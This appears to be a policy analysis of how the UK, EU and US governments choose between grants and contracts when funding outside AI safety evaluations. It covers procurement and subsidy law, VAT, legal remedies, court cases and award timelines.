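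An exempt contract carries the same enforceable duties as any other contract, and usually the same VAT. DSIT must still get value for money and may have to follow the government's general policy statement on procurement. If a project does not qualify for the research exemption, the Act has a separate ground for awarding some prototype and development contracts directly. The guidance describes this ground as wider than the exemption.

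A separate exemption for national security could cover a test that requires an evaluator to see secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks. An authority can use it only to protect national security, not, for example, to get a better price. The guidance strongly advises officials to record the risk and their reasons when they make the decision. They should also check the UK's trade agreements, where the security exceptions can be narrower. AISI's name and mission would not justify the exemption for every purchase, since many of its tests do not require secret information.

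### Subsidy control

A public body that calls a payment a grant must consider the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits how public bodies can help businesses. *Competition for Funding* describes a subsidy as support that gives an enterprise an economic advantage it could not have obtained on commercial terms. An enterprise is anyone who offers goods or services on a market, so a university can be an enterprise when it sells consultancy but not when it does independent research for publication.

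Paying a market price for a test is not normally a subsidy, because the evaluator provides equal value in return. A grant to the same evaluator may be a subsidy. If the evaluator uses the grant to build a test and then sells access to AI developers, it has an advantage over competitors that paid for their own tests.

DSIT's standard agreement makes it a basic condition that the funded work is not an economic activity and does not subsidise the recipient's other business. This suits a university that will publish everything, but a small testing company may find it much harder to keep a grant-funded benchmark separate from the benchmarks it sells. The company should settle this with DSIT before signing, because DSIT might have to recover an unlawful subsidy even if the company has already spent it.

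Authorities can give smaller subsidies by a simpler route. The 2022 Act set a limit of £315,000 on "minimal financial assistance", counted over the current financial year and the two before it. The authority and the recipient mainly have to exchange written notices about the amount. If a company wanted £200,000 from AISI and had received £150,000 of the same kind of assistance from a regional fund last year, the total would be £350,000, so AISI could not use this route for the full amount.

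AISI would then usually have to assess the grant against the Act's principles, asking, among other things, whether the money serves a public aim, whether it makes the company do something it would not otherwise do, and whether a smaller sum would be enough. Authorities must generally publish details of subsidies above £100,000 in a public database. They must also refer the largest subsidies, starting in the millions of pounds, to the Competition and Markets Authority for advice. Ministers can change these thresholds, so an official should check them before each award.

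### VAT

According to the government's grants standard, grants are outside the scope of VAT because the recipient is not selling anything to the department. An evaluator under contract generally has to charge 20% VAT, so a test priced at £100,000 costs DSIT £120,000 before any refund it can claim.

This does not always make a grant cheaper. A university that does research for the public often cannot reclaim the VAT on what it buys, so cloud computing priced at £50,000 before VAT costs it £60,000, and its budget has to cover the extra £10,000. The UK Government's *Grant Agreements* bars recipients from charging a grant for VAT that they can reclaim, so the evaluator needs to know whether it can reclaim VAT before it submits a budget.

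The tax authority looks at what the parties actually do, whatever they call the payment. If it decides that a £120,000 "grant" paid for a service, and the agreement does not let the evaluator ask for more, the evaluator may owe £20,000 of it as VAT. A small non-profit could easily have spent that money on salaries by then. An auditor might also ask why an evaluator had charged VAT on a payment that DSIT recorded as a grant.

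### What AISI has bought

In February 2024 DSIT agreed to pay Rethink Priorities £155,012 to write sets of tasks for testing AI systems. The award notice, DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024), describes a defined product, so a contract was the natural choice. DSIT awarded the contract without competition on the ground that, for technical reasons, only Rethink Priorities could supply the service.

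The notice is slightly muddled because DSIT selected the option for a purchase outside the procurement regulations but cited regulation 32 of the 2015 rules, which sets out when an authority can make a direct award under those rules. DSIT also classified the work as research and development but did not claim the research exemption. Forgoing the exemption was prudent if AISI wanted the tasks mainly for its own tests.

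In July 2025 DSIT awarded Rethink Priorities UK a much larger contract, worth £5 million, for research and evaluations on cyberattacks and on AI systems that act by themselves. This time DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. It gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. After this competition, DSIT would find it harder to argue that only one organisation can write such tasks. The direct award in 2024 may still have been justified, because the work was different and the market may have grown since then.

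DSIT wanted the £5 million of work to "support key decision-makers", which again suggests a purchase. Some of the research might have qualified for a grant if Rethink Priorities had proposed it and published the results. A contract let AISI put research and testing in the same agreement. DSIT first estimated the contract at £2.5 million and signed it for twice that, so an auditor would want to know what DSIT had added. DSIT placed the order through RM6200, a government purchasing system for AI services. That system predates the new Act, so the 2015 Regulations still apply to orders made under it.

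In October 2024 DSIT gave an intermediary, Smarter Society, a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations until the end of March. According to DSIT (2025), AISI needed the fund to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". Because AISI wanted the evaluations for itself, it was right to use a contract, even though Smarter Society would be funding other people's work. DSIT published only the total, not how much was for the company's fee and how much was for evaluators.

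AISI has also used the language of research funding for what was plainly a purchase. DSIT wrote in a notice, reproduced on the procurement website Stotles as *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, that AISI was "looking to fund research" on chemistry and biology. But DSIT invited bids for a contract, and it wanted the work in order to develop AISI's own set of evaluations. The notice listed what the supplier had to provide, including help with human uplift studies and checks on automated grading software.

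### What AISI has supported

AISI's grants for "systemic safety" are a clear case of support. They offered up to £200,000 for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI, such as in schools, hospitals or the electricity grid. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, by AISI and UKRI (the UK's main public funder of research), recipients keep the intellectual property but must make every reasonable effort to share their results and must release any software under an open-source licence.

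AISI hoped the programme would create tools that AISI and its partners could use, and it made the final choice of projects. These facts do not make the grants purchases, because a school or a foreign government could use the same tools. The duty to share makes it easy to check AISI's claim that the grants serve a public purpose.

AISI's Challenge Fund is a closer case. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 each. DSIT (2025) advertised the fund on Contracts Finder, a government website for contracts, but listed the procedure as "Other: GRANT" and the contract type as "Not applicable". Those labels show that DSIT intended to award grants, but a court would look at the projects themselves.

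Most features of the fund support DSIT's choice. The AI Security Institute invited universities and non-profits to propose research that would not happen without the money. It preferred projects in its priority areas but also accepted other ideas. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists those areas as safeguards, control, alignment and resilience in society, which are broad enough for researchers to bring projects of their own. A study of how to stop AI agents escaping human control would interest every developer.

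The fund's aims come closest to a purchase where AISI describes gaps in its own research areas and asks outsiders to fill them. DSIT listed "evaluations" among the things it hoped the research community would help develop. AISI says its teams also held a webinar to tell applicants which topics interested them most and where they saw chances to collaborate. Applicants therefore have good reason to propose what those teams need, even if nobody orders the work.

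That is common in research funding and does not make the fund as a whole a purchase, but an individual project may still be one. Suppose a non-profit proposes to write 100 sabotage tasks for £150,000. If the non-profit chooses the tasks, shares them with other trusted laboratories and publishes what it learns, a grant is reasonable. If AISI's engineers supply the list of tasks during negotiations, keep the finished tasks to themselves and plan to use them on a model due in the autumn, AISI should buy them by contract, and the fund's general aims would do little to justify a grant.

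AISI said it might pay some recipients in stages as they reached milestones. Such payments are weak evidence of a purchase, because government guidance recommends linking grant payments to satisfactory progress reports. A milestone such as "complete the second experiment" fits a grant, but one such as "deliver 50 tasks that AISI's engineers accept" does not.

The fund's rules on who can apply could also give a commercial testing company grounds for complaint. The fund is open only to universities and non-profits, so if AISI used one of its grants to get tests that the company sells, the company would have lost the chance to bid for a contract.

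### Who can challenge the choice

The UK has no equivalent of GAO's bid protests, so a supplier that thinks DSIT has disguised a purchase as a grant must bring a claim in the High Court under Part 9 of the Procurement Act, unless DSIT agrees to fix the problem. The supplier must be from the UK or from a country with a relevant trade agreement. It must also show that DSIT broke the Act and that, as a result, the supplier has suffered, or risks suffering, loss or damage.

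The supplier generally has 30 days to start a claim from when it knew or should have known of the breach. A claim to cancel a contract must also start within six months of when the contract was signed. These limits can be hard on a company that learns of a grant only when the recipient publishes a paper a year later.

If DSIT has not yet signed the agreement, the court can cancel the decision, order DSIT to act differently or award damages. In an ordinary procurement, a supplier can automatically block signature by suing during the short waiting period beforehand and telling the authority it has done so. A department that thinks it is making a grant will not normally hold a waiting period, so the supplier would have to ask the court for an interim order to prevent signature.

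After signature, the court can award damages. It must also set the contract aside in certain cases, including where the authority failed to publish a required notice before awarding it. A purchase disguised as a grant will often meet this condition, because an official who believes they are making a grant has no reason to publish one. If there is an overriding public interest in keeping the contract, the court can leave it in force, and can shorten it instead. DSIT might ask for this if an evaluator were halfway through testing a dangerous model, though it would have to explain why nobody else could finish the work.

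The new Act covers only procurements that began under it. For orders through older systems such as RM6200, a supplier would use the similar remedies in the 2015 Regulations. DSIT named the High Court as the place to seek a review of the £5 million contract.

Someone who is not a supplier may be able to apply for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. For example, a university that lost a grant competition could argue that AISI ignored its published criteria or went beyond its powers under the 1965 Act. It would need to apply promptly, and normally within three months. The court can quash the decision and order DSIT to decide again, but it rarely awards damages and would not usually choose the winner.

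A competitor whose interests the grant may affect can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review it as a subsidy, usually within about a month of the details becoming public. The tribunal can order the authority to recover the money. A testing company could therefore have to repay its grant because DSIT had given it an unfair advantage, even if DSIT was right to use a grant rather than a contract.

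## Choosing the instrument under EU law

The EU rules that apply depend on who is paying. When the European Commission pays an evaluator, including through its AI Office, it follows the EU's Financial Regulation. A ministry or agency in a member state follows national law based on Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public procurement. A German official who wants to copy one of the AI Office's arrangements therefore has to work from different legislation, though the Regulation and the Directive define a purchase in nearly the same words.

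### The Commission's own spending

The EU's current Financial Regulation, *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024), defines a grant as "a financial contribution by way of donation". It defines a public contract as a written "contract for pecuniary interest" by which the Commission obtains goods, works or services "against payment of a price". So an official has to decide whether the Commission is giving money away or paying for a service.

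A grant places obligations on the recipient, even though it is called a "donation". The Commission's guide to grants under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, describes them as "a free, non-reimbursable contribution", according to EMDESK's *Subject of the Agreement & Definitions (Articles 1–2)*. A university that receives one still signs a binding agreement and has to return any money it misspends. The Commission can also make payment depend on outputs, for instance by paying a lump sum instead of reimbursing costs. So, as in the UK, a list of deliverables does not prove that the Commission is buying.

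The Financial Regulation has no principal purpose test like the one in US law. Its rule for mixed contracts covers only mixtures of purchases, such as software and advice, so it does not help with an agreement that is half research support and half private testing. The safest course is to sign a grant agreement for the research and a separate contract for the tests.

The Commission also generally needs a "basic act", meaning a law that authorises the spending. For the AI Office, this is often the Digital Europe Programme regulation, which makes procurement the primary form of funding but also allows grants. An official therefore cannot tell which instrument to use from the funding programme alone.

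### The conditions on a Commission grant

Under the Financial Regulation, a grant may not have "the purpose or effect of producing a profit". Suppose a testing company's research project has eligible costs of €500,000, and the Commission gives the company a grant of €400,000, or 80% of those costs. If the company also earns €150,000 during the project by selling access to its new benchmark, its receipts are €550,000 and its profit is €50,000. The Commission can recover 80% of that profit, or €40,000.

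The rule does not apply to grants of €60,000 or less or to projects run by non-profit organisations, so a non-profit with the same accounts could keep the €50,000.

Grants usually require co-financing, so the company in this example has to cover the other €100,000 from its own money, income from the project or contributions from others. Horizon Europe can pay up to 100% of a research project's eligible costs, but the university may still have ineligible costs to cover.

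The EU budget may never pay the same costs twice. If a Horizon Europe grant covers half of a chemist's salary, the university can't charge that half to a second EU grant. Similarly, an evaluator that built a benchmark with an EU grant should not bill the Commission for building it again, though it could charge for running the benchmark on a new model.

The Commission must normally publish a call for proposals before it awards a grant. It can skip the call in a few cases, including when the work needs a particular type of body because of its technical competence or high degree of specialisation. That exception might help the AI Office support one of the few laboratories able to study a rare biological risk, but the project must still be one that the Commission can support by grant.

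These conditions suit most research. A university isn't trying to profit from a study of how leaked questions affect test scores. It can estimate what the researchers and computing will cost, and other funders may want to contribute because the results will be public.

Grants are much less suited to testing on demand. Suppose the AI Office wants a security company to stand ready for two years and test whichever models cause concern, starting within a week of each request. Under a grant, the company would have to budget for tests that nobody had chosen yet, and it could not earn a profit for keeping its staff available. If the grant did not cover the full cost, someone else would have to pay the rest. The model's developer has the most obvious interest in a confidential test, but the AI Office is unlikely to want the developer to help pay for it.

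A framework contract would work better than a grant. It sets the prices and terms in advance, and the Commission then signs a specific contract for each test. The company can include a profit in its price, and the Commission doesn't have to present a purchase as a donation.

### National authorities and research services

Directive 2014/24 defines public contracts as written contracts "for pecuniary interest" for works, products or services. The Directive covers services that an authority acquires from a chosen supplier, whether or not the authority intends them for a public purpose. A national regulator therefore can't avoid the Directive just because its tests will protect the public.

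The definition leaves room for grants. According to recital 4 in the Directive's preamble, quoted by Local Government Lawyer, "mere financing, in particular through grants" usually falls outside the procurement rules, and recipients must often repay the money if they do not use it as intended. But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create exemptions by themselves, and this one contains the word "usually". Recital 4 also describes acquisition broadly, as obtaining the benefit of a service, even if the authority does not end up owning anything.

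The Directive may not apply even when a national authority is clearly buying research. According to *Scope, Definitions and General Principles* (2016), Article 14 covers research and development services only if the benefits go "exclusively to the contracting authority" for its own affairs and the authority pays the whole cost. The services must also fall under certain procurement codes, which authorities use to classify what they buy.

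Suppose a Dutch ministry signs a €400,000 contract with a university to find out whether results on short tasks predict results on long ones. If the university publishes the method for anyone to use, the benefits do not go exclusively to the ministry, so the contract is exempt from the Directive. If the ministry pays the full cost and keeps the method to itself, the Directive applies. If the ministry keeps the method to itself but the university pays a quarter of the cost, the contract is exempt.

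Under Recital 35, a symbolic contribution from the university or a pretence of sharing the results does not take the contract outside the Directive. Nor does publishing an account of the work, if the ministry keeps the exclusive right to use the outcome. A public paper about a private question set would therefore not make the contract exempt.

Germany's Agency for Innovation in Cybersecurity has a project that combines research with more ordinary services. It planned a research competition of up to 36 months on how to evaluate foundation models for security work, with decisions in months 9 and 20 on whether to continue. It then invited bids for a cloud platform to run the benchmarks, according to BidSonar's *IT Services for AI Benchmarking Competition* (2025). A team that invents a new test for the competition may well be providing research services. The company that hosts the platform is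 providing an IT service, not research, even though researchers will use it.

The law on research contracts may soon change. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a *European Innovation Act* and a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the three current procurement directives. Contracts solely for research and development services would be exempt from the Public Procurement Act and come under the *European Innovation Act*, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*.

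Both are still proposals. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating the procurement law in the last quarter of 2027, according to Legislative Train's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), a page from the European Parliament's tracker of new laws. Until a new law applies, national authorities must keep using the 2014 Directive. The reform could affect the AI Office too, because the Financial Regulation lets the Commission update its detailed purchasing rules to match changes in the directives.

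### What the Court of Justice counts as a purchase

Two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, help distinguish a purchase from other dealings between an authority and an organisation. Both interpret a 2004 procurement directive, but they still matter because the 2014 Directive and the Financial Regulation also use the phrase "contract for pecuniary interest".

The first case began in 2007, when Germany's federal property agency sold a disused barracks in the town of Wildeshausen. Helmut Müller, a property developer, bid €1 million. A rival, GSSI, bid €2.5 million, and the town council preferred its plans for the site. Müller argued that the sale should have followed procurement rules. A German appeals court was inclined to agree, because it expected the town to give GSSI a contract for the building work later. It asked the Court of Justice to interpret the directive.

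In *Helmut Müller GmbH v Bundesanstalt für Immobilienaufgaben* (2010), the Court of Justice held that selling land is not a public works contract, since the authority has to be the buyer. The authority must also receive a service of direct economic benefit to it, and a town does not receive one merely by using its planning powers in the public interest. The contractor must also take on a "legally enforceable" obligation to do the work, as the legal database Lexploria puts it in its summary.

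The AI Office can also use its regulatory powers to order a developer to hand over documents about a model. Such an order is not a purchase, although the Office benefits from the documents. If the Office then pays a laboratory to examine the model, it is buying a service, even though it will use the findings to regulate the developer.

The test of direct economic benefit is hard to apply to grants. The Court's examples of such a benefit include the authority owning the building, having a legal right to use it, and having contributed to its cost. Read literally, the last example would turn almost every grant into a purchase. Recital 4, which EU lawmakers adopted four years later, makes that reading hard to defend. For an evaluation project, the authority's right to use the work is a more sensible test than the fact that it paid.

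The Court also considered how far an authority has to shape the work to count as specifying it. The authority has to define the type of building or have a decisive influence on its design, and merely examining a developer's plans is not enough. That part of the ruling concerns construction, but the same reasoning would help an AI Office official justify a grant if the official approves a university's research plan without rewriting it, though not if the official sends the university a list of 200 tasks.

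The second case concerned a radioactive drug used in medical scans. A local health authority and a public hospital in the Veneto region of Italy arranged a three-year supply from Sacro Cuore, a private religious hospital, without a competition. IBA Molecular Italy, which makes such drugs, challenged the arrangement, according to the judgment published by the Italian Senate. The authorities replied that Sacro Cuore was supplying the drug free apart from a delivery charge and, though private, belonged to the public health system.

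The region, however, had given Sacro Cuore €700,000 to produce the drug. In October 2018 the Court treated that money as payment and found that a contract can be for pecuniary interest even if the payment covers only part of the supplier's costs, as *Public contracts*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains. Authorities cannot escape the procurement rules by calling the money "funding", according to Mondaq's *European Court clarifies the application of procurement rules to healthcare*. Sacro Cuore's place in the public health system did not make the deal an exempt agreement between public authorities either.

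According to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2018), the Court looked at the whole arrangement, including related grants. This matters to governments that split AI policy between several bodies. Suppose a research ministry gives a laboratory €600,000 for "AI safety capacity", and the laboratory agrees to test ten models free for the national regulator. Neither agreement looks like a purchase on its own, but a judge who reads them together will see that the state pays €600,000 and gets ten tests.

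The answer might differ if the laboratory had planned a public testing service open to any university or company, with the regulator as only one of its users. The ministry could then argue that it had supported the laboratory's own project. That argument would be much weaker if the ministry had promised the money only after the laboratory agreed to the ten tests.

### The AI Office's tender

In 2025 the AI Office used procurement to get technical assistance on AI safety (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, according to Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The six lots total €9.08 million, an average of about €1.5 million each.

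The five risk lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, meaning wider harm to society. The sixth lot covers software to test AI agents, along with cloud support and testing methods.

Contractors on those five lots run the risk workshops and build the private evaluation tools and reporting templates. They must also fit existing public tests into the same framework and brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. On demand, they provide complex evaluations such as uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The mix of tasks varies by lot, according to the European Commission.

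FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the winning group for Lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on Lot 4, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks with partners including Algorithm Audit and the Dutch research organisation TNO. Academics from Leiden and Oxford are also taking part.

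The AI Office needed this work to carry out its own legal duty. In its notice, the European Commission tied the contracts to three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the Office monitor whether companies comply, Article 92 lets it evaluate their models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The contracts are public contracts under the Financial Regulation because the contractors supply, for a price, services that the Office uses to exercise these powers.

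FAR.AI describes its job as "technical safety research", but the research forms part of a service to the Commission, so that description does not make the payment a donation. Some of the work surely is research, and a new way to measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon might interest every laboratory in the field. But SecureBio will also supply some existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, alongside custom ones.

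The Commission could have supported related work by grant, but it would have received something different:

| What the AI Office bought | What a grant could have supported |
|---|---|
| Workshops to set risk thresholds for its own assessments | An independent study of how laboratories set thresholds |
| Evaluation tools private to the Commission | A benchmark that any laboratory can use |
| Red-teaming of particular models on demand | Research into why different red teams find different weaknesses |
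| Regular briefings for its staff | A public database of AI incidents |

A university could do everything in the right-hand column and still leave the AI Office without a test of the model it was investigating.

Buying also lets the Commission check for "professional conflicting interests", meaning other work that might stop a supplier from being impartial. This check matters because many evaluators work for AI developers as well as governments. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model "on its behalf", but they must be independent of AI providers. An evaluator that wins a tender may therefore still need a separate appointment before it carries out a formal evaluation under that article.

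### A grant for testing capacity

The Digital Europe Programme has also funded AI testing by grant. In early 2024 it invited proposals for a pilot to prepare future EU testing facilities for AI, according to the European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024). The Commission offered a budget-based grant for a "coordination and support action", which is a project to build networks or capacity rather than a typical research project.

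Under EU product safety law, such facilities test products for national authorities and develop new methods of analysis. A grant is a reasonable way to help laboratories prepare for that role, because they gain skills and equipment they can use for many authorities. The project's link to enforcement does not by itself make it a purchase.

Research grants are less closely tied to enforcement. For example, a group of universities could use a Horizon Europe grant to study why uplift experiments with novices give such different results, and the AI Office, like anyone else, could adopt the published methods.

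### Who polices a wrong choice

A testing company that thinks the Commission has disguised a purchase as a grant can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision. It normally has two months to apply. It must also show that the decision affects it directly and individually, which is easier for a losing bidder in a tender than for a company in a case where no tender was held. The court can suspend the decision in urgent cases or award damages, but both are hard to get. A complaint to the European Ombudsman is cheaper, though the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

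Auditors may find the mistake even if no competitor complains. The European Court of Auditors checks whether the Commission spends money legally, and the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, investigates suspected fraud. The Financial Regulation gives both the right to check organisations that receive grants, so an evaluator should keep records of what it did and for whom.

The Commission can reduce a grant and recover money after fraud, an irregularity or a breach of the agreement. If the evaluator does not repay, the Commission can deduct the debt from other money it owes the evaluator, a recovery method included in EUmonitor's list of articles. A non-profit with several EU projects could therefore lose income from one because of a problem in another. The Commission would have a weaker case for recovering money from an evaluator that did the work honestly if the only mistake was the Commission's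 choice of a grant instead of a contract.

Companies have stronger remedies against national authorities. EU law requires each member state to have courts or review bodies that can suspend an award, cancel it or grant damages. If an authority signed a contract without the required advertisement, the court or review body can declare the contract ineffective, which ends it at least for the future. In some cases it can fine the authority or shorten the contract instead. Local Government Lawyer's *When is a work a public work*, written when these rules still applied in England, warned that an authority that misclassified a contract risked having to pay both compensation and a fine.

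A company usually has six months after a contract is signed to seek to have it declared ineffective, and less if the authority publishes a suitable notice. The Commission can also take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking the procurement rules, even if no rival has sued.

A national grant to a testing company also risks being State aid, the EU's term for public support that favours a business and could distort trade between member states. The Commission largely avoids this risk with the grants it manages itself. Aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years is generally exempt, and there are wider exemptions for research. If a ministry gives unlawful aid above those limits, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest.

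## Estimating the time to award

The time to award seems to depend less on whether a government uses a grant or a contract than on whether the agency already has an arrangement to order from or a programme open to applications. Many people assume that a government can pay an outside evaluator faster by grant, and they are partly right, since a grant avoids most of procurement law and much of the risk of a protest. But in the few evaluation cases with public dates, the shortest wait was for a contract and the longest was for a grant.

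An official who needs a test counts the wait from the day the need arose. Published figures usually start later, when the agency asks for proposals, and stop at the award, which can come weeks before anyone begins work.

### Steps before the first day of work

The table lists the usual steps at a US agency such as NIST and what requires each one. "Habit" marks a step that an agency could drop without breaking any general law.

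| Step | Contract | Grant or cooperative agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the money is available | Statute | Statute |
| Find a programme law that authorises the award | Not needed | Statute |
| Research the market | Statute | Not needed |
| Prepare an independent cost estimate | Habit | Not needed |
| Advertise the opportunity | Statute, with exceptions | Regulation, with exceptions |
| Hold a webinar or a round of questions | Habit | Habit |
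| Judge the proposals | Statute | Regulation |
| Check the winner's record and finances | Regulation | Regulation |
| Get approval from senior officials | Executive order or agency policy | Executive order |
| Approve the role of agency staff | Not needed | Agency policy, for cooperative agreements |
| Clear any research on human subjects | Regulation | Regulation |

Federal grant regulations normally require an agency to keep a funding notice open for 60 days, though it can shorten this to 30, or less in an emergency. When an agency buys a commercial service, it only has to give suppliers a reasonable time to respond.

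NIST's *Precision Measurement Grant Program* (2026), a funding notice for physics research, describes how NIST chooses a winner. Three to eight independent reviewers rank the applications, a NIST official recommends a winner, and the grants office checks the winner's finances and past performance. The winner must also be registered in SAM.gov, the government's database of contractors and grant recipients. Registration usually takes three to five business days but can take more than three weeks. Contractors have to register too, so a small evaluator that has never worked for the government should register before applying for a grant or contract.

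A cooperative agreement adds a step because agency staff will share the work. NIST managers must approve an employee's part in a project, and NIST checks for that approval before the reviewers start. Without it, NIST removes the collaboration from the application. CAISI's scientists should ask their managers for approval while the university is still writing its proposal.

Even after the award, a grant recipient cannot start research on people or spend money on it until NIST's grants officer approves it in writing. An ethics board must first review the research or confirm that it is exempt. A small non-profit without a board has to hire a commercial one, because NIST's own board does not serve grant recipients. This could delay a human baseline, such as the one with forty network engineers, while colleagues on the same grant start running models on the tasks. The same problem can arise under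 a contract, because the federal rules on human subjects cover research under either instrument.

### The dated cases

| Award | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST chemical and biological agreements (contract) | Advance notice, 2 April 2025 | Award, 14 August 2025 | 134 |
| The same | Solicitation, 22 April 2025 | Award, 14 August 2025 | 114 |
| The same | Final deadline, 17 June 2025 | Award, 14 August 2025 | 58 |
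| The same | Award, 14 August 2025 | SecureBio's first order, 17 October 2025 | 64 |
| AISI evaluation fund (contract) | Bids closed, 9 October 2024 | Award and start, 21 October 2024 | 12 |
| AISI Challenge Fund (grant) | Opened, 5 March 2025 | Closed, 1 August 2025 | 149 |
| The same | Closed, 1 August 2025 | Listed start, 1 April 2026 | 243 |
| AI Office tender, Lot 1 (contract) | Advance notice, 28 April 2025 | Winner's announcement, 3 February 2026 | 281 |

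Sources give different starting dates for the NIST agreements because they count from different events. NIST published an advance notice on 2 April and uploaded the solicitation, which set out what it wanted, on 22 April, according to the notice's history. The earlier date should be used to measure how long suppliers waited, and the later one to compare the process with official lead times. NIST had expected the gap to be about a week, but it was 20 days. It could probably have avoided the gap by combining the two notices, which federal purchasing rules have long allowed for commercial services.

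NIST then moved the deadline from 9 May to 17 June. It answered suppliers' questions in three amendments and changed the description of the work on 29 May. The 39 extra days were about a third of the time from solicitation to award. A clearer first draft might have avoided some of that delay, although suppliers' questions can also prevent a bad purchase.

NIST used simplified procedures for this purchase, so even the simplified route can take nearly four months. NIST warned in the notices that it could not make an award until it had approvals required by a 2025 executive order on cutting costs. It has not published how much of the 58 days after the deadline it spent getting those approvals and how much it spent judging the proposals.

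These intervals exclude the weeks CAISI's staff spent deciding what to ask for. NIST also had to place orders under the agreements before any work could start. SecureBio's first order took effect 198 days after the advance notice. The last 64 of those days are weak evidence of how fast NIST can order, because NIST has not published when CAISI asked for the work. The order also fell within the 43-day government shutdown that opened the fiscal year, according to GovWin IQ's *FY 2025 Federal Contract Spending in Review*.

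The 12 days for AISI's evaluation fund are impressive but cover only the end of the process. DSIT used an existing purchasing system, and the count excludes the time spent writing the requirement and the time bidders had to respond. It also stops when Smarter Society was hired to run the fund. AISI still had to wait for evaluators to build tests, and the contract had only 161 days to run.

The Challenge Fund looks far slower, with 392 days between the first day for applications and the listed start date. But DSIT (2025) gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end date, so it is probably a placeholder, chosen because the government's financial year begins that day. The grants may have started earlier, but even if they began three months earlier, applicants would have waited about five months after applications closed. AISI chose to accept applications for 149 days, which helped researchers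 who needed time to find partners.

The AI Office's 281 days run from a notice published before the formal invitation to bid to the day SecureBio announced that its group had won. The Commission may have signed the contract on another date, and the other five lots may have taken more or less time. A Commission grant would not necessarily have been quicker. The Financial Regulation normally allows up to six months after the application deadline to tell applicants the result and up to three more to sign the agreements. Together, those limits add up to nine months, nearly as long as this tender took.

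### Published lead times

Official figures for US contracts usually measure "procurement administrative lead time", the time from solicitation to award. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) examined this lead time for Defense Department contracts and orders above $250,000. The median fell from 41 days in fiscal 2019 to 32 in fiscal 2022, according to Federal News Network. But GAO found that the median rose by 70 days for contracts and orders above $50 million.

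By this measure NIST's agreements took 114 days, more than three times the defence median. The comparison is harsh on NIST because the defence figure covers everything from aircraft to office supplies and includes orders under existing contracts, which are usually quicker. NIST was also buying a kind of test it had not bought before, from a market it did not know well.

For a civilian office, the Interior Business Center, a part of the Interior Department that handles awards for other agencies, has published targets for contracts and grants side by side:

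| Type of award | Target in calendar days |
|---|---|
| Simple change to an existing contract, such as using an option | Up to 20 |
| Order from one supplier under the office's own arrangements, up to $700,000 | 30–45 |
| Competitive order under those arrangements, up to $10 million | 45–120 |
| New commercial purchase by simplified procedures, $150,000 to $7 million | 45–180 |
| New competitive contract, $150,000 to $10 million | 90–180 |
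| New grant or cooperative agreement | Up to 120 |

The office may often miss these targets, and the dollar limits predate recent increases. The office starts counting only when the contracting officer accepts a complete package, with funding, a cost estimate, market research and a description of the work. Judging by the targets, a grant should still take less time than a slow contract and more than a quick one.

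NIST's physics programme gives a rough idea of how long the agency takes to award a research grant. NIST published the notice for a single award of up to $150,000 on 23 February 2026 and expected the winner to start in September at the earliest, at least 190 days later. Much of that time comes from holding two rounds, with short applications due in April and full ones from the finalists in June. The June deadline is 71 days before 1 September. These are planned dates, and an AI programme might need different reviewers, but 71 days is a reasonable first guess for the time between NIST receiving a complete application and the grant starting.

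### What has changed since 2025

Federal grants now go through a political review that they mostly lacked before. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, a senior appointee or their designee must approve every new discretionary award, according to *Trump Administration Signs Executive Order Governing Federal Grantmaking* by NADO, an association of regional development organisations. NADO says the review happens both before an agency announces a grant and afterwards, when the appointee checks that the project still fits the agency's priorities.

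To start a new grant programme, CAISI would probably need approval for the funding notice and again for each award. It would need fewer approvals under an existing programme. A project on the national security risks of AI may be approved quickly because the White House cares about the subject, but an appointee with many other grants to review can still delay it.

NADO predicted that the order could cause delays. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that political review has already caused them. The think tank opposes the policy, so its account is weaker evidence than award dates would be. Still, an extra approval must take some time, so a CAISI official should ask the Commerce Department how long its reviews are taking before promising a university a start date.

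The rules that OMB proposed in May 2026 would add this review to the general grant regulations. Congress has temporarily frozen those rules but not the 2025 executive order, so agencies still need the appointee's approval. The law that imposed the freeze funds the government only until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). If Congress passes no new funding by then, a shutdown could delay both grants and contracts.

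Procurement has been moving the other way. Under another 2025 order, the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation has been rewriting all of it. The council first posted interim texts, which almost every agency has adopted, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). It issued its first formal proposals in June 2026, according to Wakeman's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026). By late September it had begun eight of the twelve rulemakings it needs, including those for simplified and commercial purchases. An official therefore has to follow the agency's interim text, which can differ from the formally published regulation.

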